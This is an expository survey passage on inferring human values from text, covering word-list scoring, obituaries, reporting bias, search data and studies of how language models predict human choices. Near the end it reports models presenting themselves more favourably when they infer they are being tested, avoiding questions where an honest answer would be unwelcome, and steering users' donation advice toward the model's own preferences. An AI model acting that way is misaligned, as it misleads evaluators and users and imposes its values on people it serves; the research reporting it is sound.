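Anonymous accounts remove some of these pressures. On forums such as Reddit, people sometimes open a throwaway account for a single confession or question and then abandon it. The owner has little reason to protect the account's reputation, so m should be small, and a post admitting regret about having children is probably more informative than a cheerful one under the writer's real name. The owner may still want sympathy or approval from readers, though, and anonymity doesn't remove self-deception. Readers also can't check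 the story, which makes it easy to invent one. Daters without a photo, who were harder to recognize, rated their own profiles as less accurate than daters with a photo did.

Comparing what the same people write under their own names and anonymously would show how much of the difference comes from the audience. A bulk comparison of named and throwaway accounts would mix this effect with differences in who opens throwaway accounts and which subjects they open them for. A developer could ask writers for permission to match their accounts, but those who agreed would probably be the people with the least to hide. Matching accounts without permission would mean identifying people who had deliberately hidden who they were.

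## Values measured in large collections of text

Researchers who study values in millions of posts rarely know whom each writer hoped to impress. They usually count words, assuming that people refer most often to the values they care about most.

### Scoring text with a word list

In *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary* (2020), Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues published a list of 1,068 English words sorted under Schwartz's ten values. They drew candidate words from value questionnaires, synonyms for value terms and the 20,000 most common words on the web. At least two experts assigned each word to a single value or rejected it, which left 2,570 words. The researchers then kept only words that tended to occur with other words for the same value in at least two of four collections: fiction, personal blogs, political blogs and essays.

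To score a text, a program counts the words for each value and divides each count by the length of the text. It then subtracts the combined share of all value words from each result, so that the scores show how the values rank against each other.

| Value | Words counted | Share of the eight words | Score after subtracting 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | strong, fight | 25% | −25 |
| Benevolence | wife | 12.5% | −37.5 |
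| Security | safe | 12.5% | −37.5 |
| Each of the other seven | none | 0% | −50 |

This count treats the sentence as mainly about power, although the man is simply relieved. "I don't want to be safe" would count towards security, because the method ignores "don't". Ponizovskiy and colleagues partly intend this. They count both "dangerous" and "safe" under security, since a person who worries about safety should mention both. But the method can't distinguish someone who cares about safety from someone who rejects it.

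Other word lists have the same problem. pyliwc's *Text Analysis using custom dictionaries* applies a general-purpose list to a sentence from Barack Obama's 2009 inaugural address, which says that Americans "have chosen hope over fear". The sentence scores one positive and one negative emotion word, as if Obama had expressed both equally.

Random errors of this kind should partly cancel out in a long text, but errors that come from the subject matter won't. The dictionary lists "act" under self-direction, so a book about theatre would score high on that value however long it was. When Ponizovskiy and colleagues adjusted the scores for words such as "not" and "very", the average correlation between the scores and the writers' questionnaire answers fell from 0.16 to 0.14.

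The scores correlated only weakly with those answers. In essays that people wrote about their values and their week, the correlations were significant for seven of the ten values, ranging from 0.12 to 0.31. On Facebook, they were significant for six, ranging from 0.10 to 0.16. The correlations for power, security and conformity were not significant in either. People who used many words about power or security tended to rate self-direction highly, while people who used many words about benevolence tended to rate conformity highly. Ponizovskiy and colleagues suggest that writing about power takes some independence, whereas everyone approves of kindness. If so, a value learner that assumed people hold the values they write about would assign some writers the wrong value.

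Friends and relatives are a much better guide to a person's values than the person's writing. Once the ranking of values that most people share is removed, the average correlation between a person's ranking in text and their questionnaire ranking was 0.20 for the essays and 0.10 for Facebook. In an earlier study, the corresponding figure for people who knew the person well was 0.66.

Comparing large groups removes much of the noise but can still give a misleading answer. In American party manifestos from 1960 to 2016, Republicans used more words for openness to change than Democrats did, although surveys suggest that Republican supporters value openness less. This is probably because Republicans often use "freedom" and "liberty" to defend existing arrangements, such as gun ownership, and analyzing more manifestos would not correct for that.

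### Themes from free writing

A fixed list also limits researchers to the values its designers had in mind. In *Values in Words* (2015), Boyd, Wilson and colleagues instead derived the categories from what people wrote. They asked 767 people recruited online to write about the values that guide their lives, write about everything they had done in the past week, and fill in Schwartz's questionnaire, in random order. Participants had to spend at least six minutes on each piece of writing.

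A program then looked for words that tended to appear in the same essays. It grouped "God", "Bible" and "church", for example, into a theme the researchers called faith. They found 16 themes in the essays about values and 27 in the essays about the past week, including chores, errands, gaming and pet care. Each person's score for a theme was the percentage of their words that belonged to it.

The questionnaire scores predicted only 6 of the 27 behavior themes, while the themes from the values essays predicted 14. The essays did not predict two of the questionnaire's six, relaxation and meetings, so 11 themes were predicted by neither measure. Boyd and colleagues conclude that questionnaires are inadequate for measuring something as complex as values and that free writing is more promising.

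However, the links were weak. A theme counted as predicted if one of the values explained at least 1% of the variation in it (a correlation of 0.1). The essays also had more chances to meet this threshold, with 16 themes against the questionnaire's ten values. With 767 people, chance would produce about two correlations of that size among the 432 pairs of essay themes, so chance can't explain most of the result.

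A more serious problem is that all the evidence about behavior came from people's own accounts. Participants also answered a list of questions about their recent behavior, and their answers agreed closely with the essays, but these were self-reports too. Someone who likes to write about God may mention church in both essays, whether or not she attends more often than other people. The study therefore shows that what people write about their values predicts what they write about their week, but showing that it predicts what they do would require something like the phone data on church attendance.

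Some scores also depend on very few words. Boyd and colleagues print one participant's 84-word essay in full, as a case where free writing reveals guiding principles that the questionnaire misses. The writer scored 4.76% on the work theme, more than four times the average, but this score comes from only four words, apparently "work", "hard" and two uses of "best". One "best" is in "hoping for the best", which has nothing to do with work. The writer's high score for growth seems to come entirely from "life" and "live".

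Boyd and colleagues then applied their value themes to the status updates of 130,828 Facebook users, each of whom had written at least 200 words. They extracted a new set of themes from the updates, such as sports, cooking, religion and severe weather. The value themes were linked to many of these, while the questionnaire, which 1,260 of the users had filled in, was linked to few. But the value themes and the new themes were measured in the same updates. Although the researchers removed words that the two sets shared, a person who writes "God" will also tend to write "Jesus" and "worship". Many of the new themes were also topics rather than behavior, since people don't post about a tornado because of their values.

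Word choice can also hint at people's values when they are writing about something else. In *Understanding Individuals' Personal Values from Social Media Word Use*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues compared questionnaire answers from 799 Reddit users with up to 1,000 of each user's latest posts and comments. Users who put more weight on tradition, conformity and security swore less and used fewer sweeping words like "always". Those who cared more about other people's welfare wrote "we" and "us" more often.

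Altogether, word use explained between 13.8% and 18.2% of the variation in users' values. Part of this is probably chance, because an ordinary regression with about 50 word categories would explain about 6% of the variation among 799 people even if the categories were irrelevant. Chen and colleagues also ran a stricter test on users who were not in the training data. Given one user above the median on a value and one below it, the best program ranked the two correctly between 56% and 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy might help a charity choose the likeliest volunteers to invite from a large forum, but it is far too low for a system that has to act on one person's values.

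### What obituaries praise

*An exploration of basic human values in 38 million obituaries* (Markowitz, Mazzuchi and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this kind, applied the Personal Values Dictionary to American obituaries published on one website between 1998 and 2024.

| Value | Share of obituaries with at least one word for it |
|---|---|
| Tradition | 80% |
| Benevolence | 76% |
| Universalism | 36% |
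| Self-direction | 30% |
| Hedonism | 28% |
| Achievement, power, security, conformity and stimulation | Under 25% each |

The dictionary counts "wife", "mother" and "friend" as benevolence, so an obituary can qualify just by listing the surviving relatives. The result therefore doesn't show that three-quarters of Americans are remembered for their kindness. Tradition includes words such as "church", which may only refer to the funeral's location. "Served" counts as conformity, which helps to explain why men score higher on conformity than women, since obituaries often mention military service. The list also includes some surnames, such as Law and Ward, though removing names did not change the study's main comparisons by age and gender.

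The conventions of obituaries influence the results even where the dictionary works. The average obituary has 175 words, and a grieving family will not usually use them to describe how much the person enjoyed giving orders. A man who worked every weekend for forty years may still be described as a devoted father who loved fishing. A value learner that treated obituaries as a record of how Americans live would greatly underestimate how much of their lives they devote to getting ahead.

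One could reply that the praise is itself evidence of what people value, and this seems largely right. An obituary is short, so a family has to decide what made the life worth living, and millions of families have chosen faith and care for others over success. Relatives who praise a man for being a devoted father probably think that fathers should be devoted, even if he wasn't. Obituaries are therefore good evidence of the standards by which people want to judge a life, though they don't reliably show how the person lived.

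The reply works less well for values that obituaries leave out. Families may seldom mention power because they don't admire it, or because boasting about it at a funeral is bad manners. Reading other genres could help separate these explanations. A company announcing a new chief executive will mention achievements and influence, but probably not kindness to friends. The same person could sincerely write both an obituary and an announcement like this, so a learner that read only one would get the balance of the writer's values wrong.

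Changes over time are also hard to interpret. During the first three months of the Covid-19 pandemic, the use of words for benevolence fell by 0.37 standard deviations compared with the two months before it, and it was still low four years later. Yet Markowitz and colleagues cite evidence that people became more benevolent during the pandemic. They suggest that relatives who had seen less of the dead person had fewer caring acts to describe. The use of words for tradition fell by almost as much at first, perhaps because families could not hold the usual services. Neither decline shows that people had stopped caring about the value.

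### What people leave out

Obituaries are one case of **reporting bias**, the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme demonstrated it in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) with counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. A program that used these counts to estimate how often each act happens would rank murder above breathing.

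They attribute the bias to two habits of good communication. People leave out what their readers already know, and they write about what interests their readers. Everyone knows that people breathe, so nobody needs to say it. The bias also depends on the genre, since a sports page has far more reports of matches than of crimes.

Their counts for punctuality show the effect on more ordinary conduct. "Was late" appeared about 369,000 times and "was on time" about 24,000 times, a ratio of 15 to 1. Some of the former must be about the hour, as in "it was late", but a program that looked for statements about people found an even larger imbalance, of 31,168 to 14. In general,

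mentions of late ÷ mentions of on time = (times late ÷ times on time) × (chance of mentioning lateness ÷ chance of mentioning punctuality)

If people are really late one time in ten, the first ratio on the right is 1/9. For late arrivals to get 15 times as many mentions as on-time ones, writers must then be about 140 times as likely to mention any given late arrival. A learner given this figure could recover the true rate of lateness, but the text doesn't contain that figure.

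Much of the conduct that shows people's values is ordinary. Parents get up at night to feed a baby, neighbors return borrowed ladders, and most people left alone in a friend's house don't read the friend's letters. Almost nobody writes about these things, least of all about what they chose not to do, but someone who does read the letters may become the subject of a long post. This reporting bias makes people look worse than they are. Self-presentation makes them look better, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out, since reporting bias mostly affects accounts of conduct and self-presentation affects what people say about themselves.

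Researchers can recover some of the missing information from what writers take for granted. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day. Similarly, "he didn't even thank her" implies that the writer expects people to give thanks. Such remarks are good evidence of a norm but weaker evidence of how often people follow it, because a writer can expect thanks and rarely get any.

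Writers tend to mention an object's color only when it is unusual. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked language models for the typical colors of objects. Smaller models had exaggerated the bias in their training text, but very large ones partly overcame it. People can be misled in the same way. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) notes that blind people's beliefs about the colors of animals match the inadequate information in how sighted people talk about those colors.

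More text does not help much when writers consistently leave something out. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from captioned pictures. People seldom write captions that count objects, say where they are relative to each other, or mention what is absent. Only about 0.1% of the captions in one web collection described spatial relations. The open models they tested scored an average of 54 points below people on questions about these details, and training on more captions of the same kind did not close the gap.

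Asking people directly worked better. For the same pictures, more specific instructions produced two to three times as many captions with counts and spatial relations, and training on such captions improved the models. The same approach should work for descriptions of conduct. When Boyd and colleagues asked people to write down everything they had done in a week, people listed things like doing laundry, going to the doctor and feeding the cat. A developer who wants to know how people ordinarily treat each other could ask thousands of people for such diaries, though the writers would still be tempted to leave out whatever embarrassed them.

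### Written accounts of what people did

Text contains evidence of revealed preferences as well as stated ones. Histories, biographies, court judgments and newspapers describe what people did, and often what they lost by doing it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that machines should learn human preferences mainly from human behavior. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and elsewhere, he defends this proposal by arguing that machines need not observe all of this behavior directly, because people have been writing for thousands of years about what others did and how those affected reacted.

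To infer a preference, an observer needs to know which options a person turned down and what they believed. Written accounts can provide this information, which is missing from bare records of behavior such as bank statements. A court judgment often includes it, because the judge has to decide what the defendant knew and what else he could have done. A good historian tries to establish the same things about a general or a minister.

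One objection to learning values from human behavior is that a machine would also learn from people's crimes. In *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil*, a forum discussion of Russell's book, one reader could not see how observing human behavior would make a machine benevolent. Another replied that learning that people steal doesn't make a machine want to steal, and that behavior is not the same as preference. Written accounts make the second point more convincing. Video of a bicycle theft shows only that someone wanted the bicycle. The police report adds that the owner was upset, and the court's sentence shows that the community condemns theft.

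Writers who describe other people's conduct still have their own motives. Voltaire, who told the public about Rousseau's children, was Rousseau's enemy. But the writers of some kinds of document have reasons to be accurate. A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, and the other side's lawyer will look for mistakes. Someone who asks a forum for help because her husband gambles away the rent will get useless advice if she invents the facts. Her account is one-sided and may leave out her own debts, but she has less reason to flatter herself than someone writing a profile.

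A complaint gives evidence about both the person who makes it and the person it is about. When a tenant writes that her landlord kept the deposit for no reason, she gives some evidence about the landlord's conduct and stronger evidence that she thinks landlords should return deposits. A value learner could use the evidence about her values without establishing whether the landlord had a reason to keep the deposit.

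Reporting bias remains a problem in court records, because people don't go to court over promises that were kept. A learner that took divorce cases as typical would underestimate how well most marriages go. Novels describe ordinary choices much more often, along with the thoughts behind them, but an author imagined those choices, so they are evidence of what the author, and perhaps the readers, found believable.

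Some acts are also easier than others to extract from text on a large scale. *Identifying civilians killed by police with distantly supervised entity-event extraction* (2017) describes an attempt to search news articles automatically for the names of people killed by police. The paper recommends deaths as a test case because they are a well-defined type of event, so it is fairly clear when two articles describe the same one. Few acts that reveal values are so well defined, and two friends may disagree, for example, about whether one betrayed the other.

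Large collections of text also include research on the gap between stated and revealed preferences. A learner trained on the head counts in Ohio churches could discount claims of weekly attendance, and one trained on the experiments with hypothetical payments could discount promises to donate, which tend to exceed what people actually give. This research may be the most useful correction that text offers, because it includes measurements. But researchers have checked only a few behaviors, many of them in the United States, and their corrections vary between studies.

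### Search queries as unguarded writing

Search queries are also a form of writing, and people have little reason to impress anyone with them. They usually type alone, and a misleading query would bring up the wrong results. The economist Seth Stephens-Davidowitz, who once worked at Google, has argued that searches reveal attitudes people hide from surveys.

In a 2014 article in the *Journal of Public Economics*, Stephens-Davidowitz measured how often searches in different parts of the United States included a racial slur. He then compared Barack Obama's share of the vote in each area with that of John Kerry, the previous Democratic candidate, who is white. Obama did worse than expected where such searches were common. He estimated that racial prejudice had reduced Obama's share of the national vote by about four percentage points in both 2008 and 2012, a larger effect than survey-based studies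 had found. The list experiments, by contrast, found no clear sign that people hide racial prejudice from interviewers.

Most parents would say that they want the same things for their sons and daughters, but he also reported that American parents were about two and a half times as likely to search for "Is my son gifted?" as for "Is my daughter gifted?" They were about twice as likely to ask whether a daughter was overweight as whether a son was, although boys were slightly more likely to be overweight.

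The searches are hard to interpret. A person may type a slur to find racist jokes, to look up a news story or to learn where the word comes from. Stephens-Davidowitz left out a spelling that is common in rap lyrics, which deals with one source of confusion but not the others. His data also describe areas, not individuals, so the people who made the searches may not be the people who voted against Obama. Areas where such searches are common may also differ in other ways that affected the vote, though he tried to control for many of these.

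The parents' searches are ambiguous too. A mother who asks whether her daughter is overweight may care more about girls' looks than boys', or she may know that other children are crueler to heavy girls. Only parents in doubt will ask, so the searches reveal little about the many who never thought of the question. This is another form of reporting bias, since people search for what they don't know or can't ask anyone else.

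The search engine also influences what people type by suggesting ways to finish a query, and its owner can change how it works at any time. Google once offered a service that estimated flu levels from searches. In early 2013, its estimate of the share of doctor's visits for flu-like illness was more than double the official figure. Health officials could discover that error because doctors report their cases, but nobody keeps a similar count of how many parents privately hope for more from their sons than from their daughters.

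## What language models trained on text learn about human choices

Unlike a word list, a language model learns from the whole text, and people can use it to predict what others would do in situations that no document describes. If its predictions match records of behavior, text contains more information about human choices than one would infer from the word counts. If they match what people believe about one another, a value learner built on the model would learn those beliefs, including the mistaken ones.

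### Gambles and candies

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested models on predicting people's choices and on inferring preferences from choices.

The predictions were about gambles. Suppose someone can have $40 for certain or a 50% chance of $100. The gamble's expected value, its average payoff over many plays, is 0.5 × $100 = $50, so a person who cared only about the average would take it, but many people prefer the $40. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people depart from expected value in regular ways, such as tending to avoid risk when a gain is likely but seek it when there is a small chance of a large gain, as buyers of lottery tickets do.

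Liu and colleagues took 9,831 such problems from an existing dataset, each answered by at least 15 people. They asked five models what a participant would choose. The table gives the results when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

| Predictions by | Correlation with expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
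| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value, so GPT-4o greatly overestimated how much the participants calculated. When it had to answer immediately, its predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with expected value and 0.48 with people's choices, so skipping the reasoning didn't make its predictions more accurate. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o gave less rational predictions, which were closer to what the human participants chose.

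The difference between 0.94 and 0.48 arises partly because the forecasts were all or nothing, while the human data are proportions. With step-by-step reasoning, a model gave the same answer every time. If 65% of people take a gamble, a forecast that correctly picks the majority's choice is still off by 35 points. People's correlation with expected value would therefore have been below 1 even if the majority had always picked the gamble with the higher expected value. But this doesn't explain why GPT-4o's forecasts followed expected value so much more closely than they followed people's choices.

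For the second test, Liu and colleagues used a 2017 experiment in which participants saw 47 choices that somebody else had made between bags of candies. The chosen bag always contained one particular candy, X, and participants ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked X. For example, taking X instead of a bag with both A and B in it is stronger evidence than taking X when there was nothing else. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97. Both rankings were also close to the one given by Bayes' rule for a rational but slightly noisy chooser. When electric shocks replaced the candies, so that the chooser was picking the least bad option, the correlation between GPT-4o's ranking and people's fell to 0.87.

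People interpret each other's choices as if the chooser were rational, even though their own choices often aren't. GPT-4o's predictions reflected the same assumption, so they matched people's inferences about each other much better than they matched people's actual choices. The comparison is incomplete because nobody asked people to predict choices in the same gambles. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people expected others to be closer to indifferent about risk than they were themselves, which suggests that human forecasters would have made a similar mistake.

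A value learner that assumes people's choices reflect their preferences would treat errors as preferences. For example, it would take a smoker's failure to quit as a sign that he likes smoking.

### Edited text as an explanation

Liu and colleagues suggest that the training text may be part of the reason language models overestimate how well people reason. Blog posts, news articles and books go through rounds of editing that remove mistakes and logical fallacies. This would be similar to reporting bias, with the text leaving out ordinary muddled reasoning.

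The idea is plausible, but they didn't test it. A test could train one model on the first drafts of a set of documents and another on the published versions. There are other explanations. Textbooks explain how to calculate an expected value, and asking a model to reason step by step encourages it to do the calculation. Developers had also post-trained all five models, partly on human ratings, and raters may have rewarded correct reasoning. The experiments therefore can't show whether pretraining or post-training made the forecasts too rational.

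*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini avoided risk more than the real participants they were supposed to simulate, so models don't always err towards maximizing expected value.

### More advanced models

Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, which are now several generations old. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked the models to make their own choices between gambles, rather than predict people's choices, and gave the same gambles to 360 Americans.

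The choices of leading models trained for reasoning had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of someone who always maximizes the expected payoff, compared with less than 0.5 for leading conversational models. The highest correlation between any leading model and the human participants was only 0.42. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, on which people depart sharply from expected value, so it probably exaggerates the usual difference between models and people.

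This study compared two versions of a small open model, Olmo 3, that share the same pretraining. The version trained for reasoning chose like a payoff maximizer, while the conversational version did not, so the difference must come from post-training. Ge and colleagues think training for mathematical reasoning is the main factor.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models 16 classic questions from psychology, 100 times each. Six concerned preferences, such as how people feel about losses, and ten concerned beliefs, such as estimates of probability.

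One of the preference questions has two parts. In the first, you have received $1,000 and can take another $500 for certain or a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, you have received $2,000 and must choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both parts offer the same choice between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the sure amount in the first and gamble in the second.

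More advanced models gave more human-like answers to preference questions. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six questions, the later but small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. More advanced models were also more accurate on belief questions. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of the ten questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. The paper appeared in January 2026, but these models date from 2023 and 2024, so these trends may not have continued in later models.

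Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B were in both studies, so a difference in models can't fully explain why Bini and colleagues found human-like answers while Liu and colleagues found too much rationality. The difference in questions is a more likely reason. Bini and colleagues used the original wording of famous experiments, which psychologists have reprinted many times alongside the typical human answer, so a model may have learned the answer with the question. But people's typical mistakes on the belief questions are just as famous, and the larger models mostly avoided them, so memorization can't be the whole explanation.

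Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback made the models' preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power made their beliefs more accurate. They didn't compare any model before and after post-training, so their data can't confirm this.

They also tried to make the answers more rational. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor raised the rate of rational answers to preference questions by about 4%. They then added a summary of a well-known paper on people's errors with gambles and told the models to avoid those errors, which lowered the rate by about 29% on the three questions they checked. A value learner given research on human biases may therefore still fail to correct for them.

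### The same model before and after post-training

The best way to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training is to compare a base model, which has had only pretraining, with its post-trained version. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) did this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses, then measured the probability each model assigned to the participant's response.

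The base model did better in almost every comparison. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, but they have grown. Among instruction-trained Qwen models, for example, the average rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving. Pretraining on text thus seems to teach models a good deal about what people do, and post-training makes them somewhat worse at predicting it.

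Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found that the effect of post-training on how well a model predicts people's decisions depends on the situation. They compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on several kinds of decision and counted how often each type of model predicted better. They left out pairs in which neither model predicted well or either failed to give usable answers.

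| Decisions | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Games with one round | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Even in the games with several rounds, which included bargaining over money and deciding whether to trust a seller, the post-trained models tended to do better in the first round. In bargaining they won 61 to 32 in round one, but the base models won 82 to 4 from round two onwards, when people had begun to repay good treatment and punish bad. The human players were facing language models, though most didn't know it, so games between people might go differently.

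Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-trained models predict the behavior people endorse rather than the behavior they exhibit. This distinction is close to the one between stated and revealed preferences. The raters who help train a chatbot prefer fair and cooperative answers, even those who would take revenge in a real negotiation.

A formula for the result of standard training on human ratings shows how this could happen:

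π_new(x) ∝ π_base(x) · exp(r(x)/τ)

Here π_base(x) is the probability that the base model gives to answer x, and r(x) is the reward, which reflects how much raters like that answer. τ sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to the base model. Suppose the base model correctly predicts that 60% of cheated players will forgive and 40% will retaliate, and that forgiving earns one more unit of reward than retaliating because raters prefer it. The new model then gives forgiveness a probability of 80% with τ = 1, and 92% with τ = 0.5. Training hasn't taught the new model anything false about people, but if it uses these probabilities as a forecast, it will overestimate how often they forgive.

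Post-training improved predictions of choices between gambles in the lottery test by Shapira and colleagues, so it may not explain the poor forecasts in the test by Liu and colleagues. The two tests differ, however, because Shapira and colleagues recorded each model's immediate probabilities without letting it reason first.

Both of these studies cover only models whose base versions are publicly available. They can't show how post-training has changed the leading closed models.

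The harm to predictions seems to come from what developers train models to do, rather than from further training itself. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports that tuning models on people's preferences between answers can make the models' responses less human-like, while training models on human-written responses made their output harder to tell from human writing.

### Centaur

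Centaur takes this approach further by using choices instead of written responses. Marcel Binz and colleagues, who described the model in *Nature* in 2025, trained an existing language model on records of psychology experiments. According to Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, these records contained more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks, and Centaur predicted people's choices better than the specialized models psychologists had built for each task.

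The records show every option a person had and what happened after each choice, which most text does not. Centaur also improved on tasks that were not in its training data. In the later tests by Binz and colleagues, this gain averaged 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10), about twice the loss they measured from ordinary post-training. But most of the choices came from short laboratory tasks, which reveal more about how people learn and take risks than about loyalty or honesty.

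Pirolli objects that Centaur predicts what people do without explaining the thinking behind it. A value learner would still have to infer what the person wanted.

Other critics suspect that Centaur relies on shortcuts. Someone who has pressed the left button nine times will probably press it again, and a model can predict this without using the fact that the left button gives larger rewards. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this suspicion. In the stronger version, a person's earlier choices are enough to predict the next one, so a model could do without the instructions, the options and the rewards. In a weaker version, the model uses the transcript's recurring layout to find the choices but doesn't use the meaning of the text. Earlier studies tested only part of the stronger version.

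Some evidence suggests that Centaur does more than copy a person's earlier choices. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) discusses a task in which some people plan ahead and others repeat whatever was rewarded. When Centaur's developers had it make all the choices, with no person's choices to copy, its runs showed a similar mix of the two strategies. The gain on new tasks is weaker evidence than it seems, because a rule such as "people repeat themselves" would also help with new experiments, though it wouldn't help a value learner advise someone choosing a career for the first time.

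### Flattering answers

Language models, like people, present themselves favorably in questionnaires. Aadesh Salecha and colleagues reported this in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024, using surveys of the Big Five personality traits. According to the summary in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and other models shifted their answers towards desirable traits when they could infer that they were being evaluated. The shift was larger in more recent models.

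Later models still describe themselves favorably. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gives average scores on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Trait | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
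| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 |

GPT-5 scores about 1.6 human standard deviations above the average person on conscientiousness and about one below on neuroticism. These scores may be accurate, since developers train chatbots to be careful and calm, so they don't prove on their own that the model exaggerates. The shift that Salecha and colleagues found is better evidence of social desirability bias, because a model's character shouldn't depend on whether it is taking a test. The bias could come from pretraining, since the text includes people's flattering descriptions of themselves, or from post-training, where raters may reward pleasant answers. Both results come from post-trained models, so they don't show which stage is responsible.

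Recent models also rate other people's motives more favorably than humans do. In the main scenario of *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026), a doctor reports a colleague for billing an insurer for services never provided. People and models rated the doctor's possible motives on a six-point scale. Google's Gemma 4 rated concern for others about one point higher than people did, and the wish to harm the colleague half a point to a point lower. Four Claude models, including Fable 5.1, showed the same pattern to varying degrees.

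The difference was larger when Gemma 4 had to name a motive itself. In a similar story about an insurance employee, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people's answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, depending on whether and where the employee reported them, compared with at most 1% of the model's answers. When the story included a sentence giving the employee a grudge, the model's figure rose to between 55% and 93%. The model could therefore give spite as a motive but rarely did so without a hint.

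To check whether Gemma 4's ratings hid a harsher judgment, Wu and Shi trained simple detectors to read each motive from the model's internal activity. For selfishness and malice, the internal signal was about as low as the ratings, so they found no sign of concealment. For duty and concern for others, the ratings were higher than the internal signal. The detectors may miss information that the model stores in some other form. Wu and Shi also ran the base version of Gemma 4, but its ratings covered too narrow a range of the scale for the comparison to show which stage of training was responsible.

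The doctor is fictional and has no true motives to check against, so people's ratings could be too cynical. They are still a better guide than the models' ratings to how people judge one another, and the models didn't reproduce them as they had with the candies. A value learner with the same tendency as the models would usually conclude that a volunteer cared about the homeless, even if he was there to impress his employer.

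### Models' own stated and revealed preferences

Researchers have also looked for a stated–revealed gap in the models themselves. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models general questions and then presented specific cases. For example, they asked whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, then had the model choose "she" or "he" for a nurse and for an engineer. They measured the gap as

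D = |P(principle in specific cases) − P(principle in general)|

If a model endorses a principle every time it is asked in general terms but follows it in 60% of cases, D is 0.4. Across all topics, D averaged 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Some of these differences may not be inconsistencies. One general question asked whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, while the specific cases asked the model to play Peter or Kate and pick someone. A person could answer the two differently without contradicting themselves. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) add in *AI Revealed Preferences* that the specific cases were hypothetical, so the answers to both kinds of question were closer to stated than revealed preferences. In their own experiments, 20 models had to start on whichever task they chose. The models tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would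 be unwelcome.

The measured gap also depends on which answers researchers allow. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had 24 models rank 16 values, first through abstract comparisons and then through choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When models had to pick a side both times, the match between the two rankings varied widely. Letting them answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons improved the match because only the firmer preferences counted. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When models could also give those answers in the dilemmas, many did so nearly every time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below, mostly because few definite choices were left to compare.

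The gap may also run in the same direction as the human one. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in standard preference tests than in strategic games. None of these four studies was designed to compare base with post-trained models, so they don't show whether such gaps come from human writing or from later training.

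*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that five leading models had consistent preferences. The study then tested whether these preferences influenced the models' work when the models were not told to act on them. On a question-answering test, two models were more accurate, by less than one percentage point, when the work concerned something they preferred. One model showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no significant effect. On complex tasks that required the models to act on their own, preferences made no detectable difference.

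All five models gave donation advice in line with their own preferences, even to simulated users with different priorities. A person who asks such a model which charity best fits their values may therefore get an answer that partly reflects the model's values.

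## Systems given people's statements or their choices

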